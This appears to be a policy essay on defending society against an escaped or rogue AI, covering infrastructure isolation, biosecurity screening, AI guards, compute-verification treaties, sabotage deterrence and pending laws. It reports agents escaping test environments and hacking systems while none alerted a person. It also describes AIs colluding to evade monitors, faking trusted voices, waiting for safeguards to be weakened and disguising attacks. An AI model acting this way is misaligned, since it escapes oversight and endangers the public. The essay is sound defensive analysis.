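Essential services must keep running without outside networks, whether an attacker or the government has cut the connection. On 6 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify, which asks operators to prepare to disconnect from business partners' networks and, if that fails, to replace damaged systems or work by hand (American Hospital Association, 2026). Operators should be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. Australia wants its operators to be ready for three months of isolation (iTnews, *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*). In July, CISA and allied agencies recommended building isolation points into control systems so that staff can contain an attack while services continue (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure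 during cyberattacks*).

CISA was planning for conflicts between states, but the same preparations would help in a shutdown aimed at AI. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments "no regret" when they would be worthwhile even if the feared danger never came.

All of this is only advice, and many operators are far from following it. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should never have been online, and some had no password. An industry coalition responded by asking CISA for binding rules, but only for equipment that federal agencies own.

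Manual operation can work well. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the breakers themselves. But it takes many people. Keeping one person at a site around the clock requires about five employees, so a water company with 200 pumping stations would need 1,000. If the company identified its 20 most important stations beforehand, it could manage with 100 employees, as long as they had practised.

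Gruetzemacher also wants every large power station and grid to keep a physical shutdown that no software can block. Restarting would require two people to identify themselves in person, so an AI could not turn the power back on by itself.

Staff need a way to talk to each other during this. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, advises operators to set up backup channels with the federal agency responsible for their sector. CISA has long run a shortwave radio programme, SHARES, which works without telephone lines or the internet. An AI could imitate a familiar voice on the radio, so operators should agree on code words beforehand, write them on paper and use each one only once.

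### Biological orders, food and medicine

RAND researchers judged an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, and an AI would need physical materials to cause one. Since 2009, a consortium of companies that make DNA to order has screened orders against lists of dangerous organisms and checked who the customers are. Companies outside the consortium need not follow its rules. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI-designed variants of known toxins could get past the screening software. Even after an update, the software missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. Gruetzemacher also proposes monitoring the equipment that biological engineering requires, which might catch someone who had avoided the companies that screen orders. He notes that legislative work on biological risks has advanced, but doubts whether it has enough political support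 to become policy.

Food reserves are a simpler matter. A person can get about 2,000 kilocalories from 0.6 kilograms of wheat, so feeding 10 million people for 90 days would take

10 million × 0.6 kg × 90 = 540,000 tonnes.

At $250 a tonne, this would cost $135 million, or about $14 a person, plus storage. The wheat would be of little use without mills, bakeries and lorries that could run during a blackout, and these are probably harder to arrange than the grain.

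According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Some states hold reserves for other reasons. Finland keeps at least six months of grain, and Switzerland requires companies to store several months' supply of staples and some medicines. Medicines are harder to stockpile than wheat because they expire, and some, such as insulin, have to stay cold. Cold countries would also need a plan for heating, since a winter shutdown could interrupt the gas supply.

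### AIs that guard against other AIs

Many people hope that other AIs would restrain a rogue one. These AIs would probably greatly outnumber an escaped model and run on better hardware. They could repair software, read logs and watch for unusual behaviour much faster than any human team. AIs already do some of this, and a language model helped flag the July break-in at Hugging Face. Perhaps only another superintelligence could catch one that could get past every human safeguard.

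But if that is true, people would also be unable to stop the guards if they worked together. Guards might fail together without any plot, too, because similar models share training data and blind spots. Suppose each guard misses a rogue 10% of the time by chance, and there is a 5% chance that all of them fail at once, through a common flaw or collusion. The chance that n guards all miss the rogue is

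0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^n.

This is 14.5% with one guard, 5.1% with three and 5.0% with ten, so adding guards after the first few hardly helps. Using models from different developers, trained in different ways, might lower the 5%.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a discouraging example, since many wrote that the attack was wrong but none alerted a person. Nobody had asked them to act as guards, however, and developers can test the guards they appoint. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research had GPT-4 check code written by another copy of GPT-4, and tested the checker's honesty by including programs they knew to be harmful. A guard that covered for its copies would probably approve these programs too, and so reveal its dishonesty. A superintelligence might learn to recognise the planted programs, so the test is more convincing for models of about today's ability.

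Even loyal guards could act too late to protect infrastructure. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, published on 1 December, points out that operators can't patch industrial control systems within three days. If an attacker can exploit a flaw after one day and a water plant needs 60 days to test and install the patch, the plant is exposed for 59 days. Using AI to write the patch faster would barely help, because the plant would still have to test and install it. The plant's owner could disconnect the equipment from the internet much sooner. CISA has also called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

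The balance also depends on who gets the best models. Defenders who have them six months before attackers do can find and fix many flaws first, but that advantage largely disappears if a cheap open-weight model is nearly as good.

### When an attacker needs only one gap

Critics object that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one gap. A country has thousands of water plants and millions of people who could be deceived. Even isolated systems aren't always safe. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection.

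Luuk replies that even if a flaw exists, the AI would still have to find it, obtain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before people responded. How hard this is depends on the system.

The strength of the objection also depends on how much damage an AI could do through a single gap. An AI that broke into one water plant could poison a town or cut off its water, but it would still be a long way from controlling a country. Defenders can limit what each break-in gives it by using separate passwords for every plant and separate codes for every group of missiles. The objection is much stronger for a pandemic, where one release might be enough, so I would put biological safeguards ahead of most other defences.

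Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can also deter an AI, because it makes a takeover harder to plan and a shutdown easier for leaders to order. If a 0.1% chance of losing 1 billion people justifies a shutdown that would kill 1 million, then a 0.01% chance would be enough once food reserves and hand-operated pumps had cut the shutdown's expected deaths to 100,000. An AI that knew this would expect an earlier and harsher response. Deterrence would work poorly on an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon, since it would have little to lose.

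States could deter each other in a similar way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War to argue that the United States should prepare to withstand AI-assisted attacks instead of relying on winning the race to advanced AI.

These measures are easier to justify if they also help in ordinary times. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life in complex economies. A country that gained $500 billion a year from AI and lost $300 billion to accidents would do worse than one that gained $400 billion and lost $100 billion. The more cautious country could be better off even if it adopted AI later.

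Companies still have strong reasons to remove safeguards that slow them down. Luuk expects commercial pressure to lead them to give AI wider powers and gradually weaken approval steps. An AI waiting for a better moment might not need to bypass those steps if its owners were already removing them.

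## Limits set by national law and international agreement

Food reserves and hand-operated pumps help a country live through a shutdown, but they don't stop a developer abroad from building the AI that makes the shutdown necessary. Off switches that a government requires by law or has built into chips also don't stop copies of the AI that run on foreign machines.

### Why stopping alone buys little time

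On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well an AI's goals match what people intend. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

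Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Such a small effect is unsurprising, since the company's other research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The delay could still be worth a lot if Anthropic uses it to fix a flaw that would have let a model escape.

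A whole country would gain more time by stopping, though perhaps not enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

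The number of developers matters as well as their speed. Suppose ten of them could build a dangerous AI, and each has a 5% chance a year of losing control of it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If one country shut down the four developers on its territory, the chance would still be 26%. These figures are invented, and the 26% holds only if the other six developers don't speed up in response.

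### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty with commentary. Like *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), one of its predecessors, it borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It bars members from building a superintelligence or letting anyone on their territory build one. Nobody knows at what point an AI would become that capable, so the draft restricts the steps that lead there, starting with how many arithmetic operations may be used to train a model.

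| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing |
| Over 10^24 | Banned, except for approved uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Over 10^23, to train an existing model further | Banned |

The lower limit corresponds to about a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed:

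10^22 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 operations per second) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

The same 16 chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed during training. That limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by then. Members could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

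Members would then require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a facility declared to the coalition's technical body. Members would have 120 days to find these chips, move them and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers, which they would update every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, since otherwise a country could report chips as scrap and hide them.

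Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites were doing. Running an existing model would be allowed, but training a new one above the lower limit would require permission and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would need physical access at first, because nobody has yet built reliable tamper-resistant devices that report a chip's use. The technical body could pause a training run that produced worrying abilities. An Executive Council would sit above this body, with the United States and China as its only members at first, each with a veto.

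The most contentious part is a ban on research that advances frontier AI. Scher and colleagues propose it because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

Enforcement begins with export controls that deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If a state or company tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to "other means at their disposal", wording broad enough to cover sabotage or an air strike. The agreement would stay in force until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over a period of years, which could take decades.

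The register may be the most valuable part of the draft for stopping an AI that has already escaped, because it would give officials the list of chip locations they now lack. The draft would help less with ordering a shutdown, because its council acts only by consensus and its controls focus on training. Scher and colleagues say governments would also need more invasive controls on running models if somebody had already trained one that could do catastrophic harm just by running, or one that could automate much of AI research. In late 2026, AI does a growing share of the leading developers' research, so the second condition may be nearly met.

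### What inspectors could see, and what they could miss

Verification, or checking that other states keep an agreement, is feasible mainly because advanced AI still takes thousands of specialised chips. TSMC makes most of them on ASML's machines, so inspectors could follow new chips from a small number of factories. A large site with 100,000 H100 chips, at 700 watts each, would also draw 70 megawatts before cooling, which a grid operator could hardly overlook. Satellites can detect the buildings, the substations and the heat.

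Inspectors could not detect a site with only 16 chips from its electricity use, and a cheating state might connect a thousand of these sites. The draft forbids connecting them, and slow links between sites make it harder to train across them, but inspectors would have to find the links to enforce the ban.

Existing chips are a bigger difficulty than new ones. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 100,000, running together at 40% of full speed, could reach the draft's upper training limit in

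10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 25,000 seconds,

or about seven hours. Scher and colleagues therefore care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small a share they make up. They also doubt that voluntary registration would work, because China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and the reverse.

A state's chance of hiding its chips depends partly on how many sites it uses. If each secret site has a 20% chance of discovery in a year, a single site has an 80% chance of staying secret, but ten sites have only an 11% chance of all staying secret. A cheating state would do better with one large site, perhaps inside a military base with its own generators, although such a site is also the easiest kind to spot on satellite images.

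Progress in software would slowly undermine the scheme. According to figures Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If this continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single good idea can also bring several years of progress in one. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years.

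The cost of running a model is falling even faster. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Because these are the costs of using a model, they show what a small hidden site could do with a model it already had, but not how quickly a limit on training would lose its effect. If the whole 13-fold saving came from needing less computation, 16 unmonitored chips could do next year what takes about 200 today.

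These are reasons to start early, as Scher and colleagues want. For the same reasons, a treaty signed in 2030 would need much lower limits and far more inspectors than one signed now.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors could count

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Monitoring is possible because a bomb requires kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants and usually years to make. Inspectors weigh the material, seal it and film the rooms where it is stored. Enriched uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can pick up long afterwards by wiping a wall with a cloth.

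Missiles were even easier to verify. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. Each side also counted the other's silos from space, so neither had to rely on an international body's findings. Several of their arms treaties forbade interfering with the other side's satellites and sensors.

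Chemical weapons are harder to control because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. A member can also demand an inspection of any suspicious site at short notice, but none is known to have done so, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | AI |
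|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Uranium, plutonium, missiles | Declared plants and stocks | Chips |
| What helps them | Few large plants; traces that last | Visible destruction of stocks | Few chip makers; heavy power use |
| What they can miss | Undeclared plants | Banned work in an ordinary chemical plant | A banned training run on permitted chips; copied weights |

Inspection works best at declared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but international investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Still, some inspection is much better than none. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme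 after signing.

AI chips, like uranium, are scarce and countable, but inspectors would also have to determine what the chips are being used for. From outside, a chip that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, and a thief can carry a stolen model out of the building on a portable drive. Nuclear treaties could also tolerate some cheating, because 50 hidden warheads hardly mattered when each side had 6,000. Scher and colleagues credit the non-proliferation treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons outside it. They argue that a single failure of that kind could be fatal with superintelligence, so an agreement on AI would have to work better than the best of these precedents, even though AI is harder to inspect.

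### Deterrence by sabotage

States that could not agree on inspections might still restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war and survive it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, a state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already roughly in this position, since none of them could accept a rival's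 superintelligence, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.

The threat works only if sabotage is likely enough. Suppose a bid for dominance costs 10, has a 50% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes, and is worth 100 if it does. When rivals find and stop such bids with probability d, the bid is worth

(1 − d) × 0.5 × 100 − 10.

This is negative only when d is above 80%. If rivals catch half of all attempts, the bid is still worth 15, and a government that cared only about this sum would go ahead.

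Detection is therefore the weak point, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Radar can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a breakthrough in a training method might go unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on because they have thousands of employees, enormous buildings and poor security by military standards. States could also allow inspections that protect commercial secrets. The reply is fairly good for large projects today, but it would weaken if companies improved their security, which they need to do to keep models from being stolen or escaping.

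Red lines are also hard to draw. AI improves a little every month, so a state might never find the moment when a rival's project turned from ordinary competition into a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues point to what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. That would have been a clearer line in 2025 than it is now. AI now writes most of the leading developers' code while people still direct the research, so a rival would have to judge how much human direction is enough to keep a project short of the line.

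The proposal could also lead to escalation. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions its stability. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, but under this scheme a state would strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at a rival that may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by having states agree in advance on what sabotage to expect, start with the mildest kinds, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack on one would kill few people. A government that had just lost a $50 billion data centre might still retaliate, even if the attack was of a kind agreed in advance.

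The scheme deters governments, but a rogue AI has no reason to respect it. The AI could even exploit the scheme by making its own attack on a data centre look like a rival state's sabotage. But a state that had prepared to disable a rival's data centres would also know how to do so if the rival lost control of its AI and asked for help.

### The case against limits

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and hurt industry and financial markets. Existing models would keep running, and medical AI could get an exemption, but a halt lasting decades would still delay many benefits. If more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a 20-year halt would mean 20 million preventable deaths, equal to 0.25% of the world's 8 billion people. By that measure, the halt is worthwhile if it lowers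 the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the risk at around 10%, which would easily justify the halt if it worked. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that a halt would only give the lead to a less careful developer, would conclude from the same calculation that the halt is not worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of a halt. Writing with Bommasani, they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Scher and colleagues agree that resilience is worth having but doubt it would be enough, because some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are cheap to launch and very expensive to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have a head start of a few years.

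Cheating is a more serious objection. If careful developers stop while a secret project continues, the rule-breakers end up with the world's most capable AI. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement to race it. They considered a stricter plan that would destroy existing chips, so that a country that broke the agreement would need perhaps a decade to rebuild. They rejected it partly because people would lose the safe uses of current AI. With the chips intact, a government that expelled the inspectors could start training at once, and the other members might have only weeks to respond.

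A dictator could also use inspectors who know where every large computer is and what every leading researcher is working on. Two governments would hold vetoes over everyone else's AI. Scher and colleagues answer that power would be even more concentrated without an agreement, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off or impossible, people would live under the surveillance for decades with little benefit. Gathering chips into fewer buildings would make an AI easier to switch off, but it would also mean that coup plotters, a foreign missile strike or an AI that had got into the guards' systems would need to seize or destroy fewer places.

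### Rules already in force

The European Union has the broadest powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate these models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

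The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, a gap similar to the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. Taking a model off the European market would also not stop its developer from running it in Texas.

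The American chip rule instead aims to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power. It took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to those companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent these chips at all.

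The rule is a tool of competition, but a data centre that has to check whether its customers are Chinese would also more easily notice a customer that is not a person. However, the rule could make a later treaty harder. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will have to follow a second supply chain, run by a government with less reason to show it to them.

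### Talks between governments

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would also share testing methods.

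A working channel between the United States and China would help with the hardest problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which was that players could not tell whether China was an enemy or a fellow victim. But as of 17 November the two governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

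Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Describing the outcome, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets in a small battle. Both versions go further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither comes with a known way to check compliance. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dispute over chips also remained unsettled, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

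United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended that week with even less agreed. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules for machines that kill without human control. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. American opposition also weakened the text, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

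The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block an agreement, and the countries building the most advanced weapons have the most reason to do so. MIRI's draft would give only two countries a veto, which would make decisions easier. But those two are the main competitors, and one of them has just rejected global rules.

### Bills before Congress

American lawmakers have proposed much stronger limits, and none of them is law.

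| Bill | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a developer may release an advanced model | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
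| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the first three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and that none would override stronger state laws. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the MONITOR Act might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to notice such a model because they would already be on site.

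Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time, so the rules would apply to very different systems from the ones Congress debated.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the aim closest to that of MIRI's draft. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems. That is a real drafting problem, but any ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has to forbid something short of it, and the bill's supporters would say that it is meant to do so. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This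 ban would cover the same activity that Hendrycks and colleagues chose as a red line. Without foreign agreement, it would bind only American developers.
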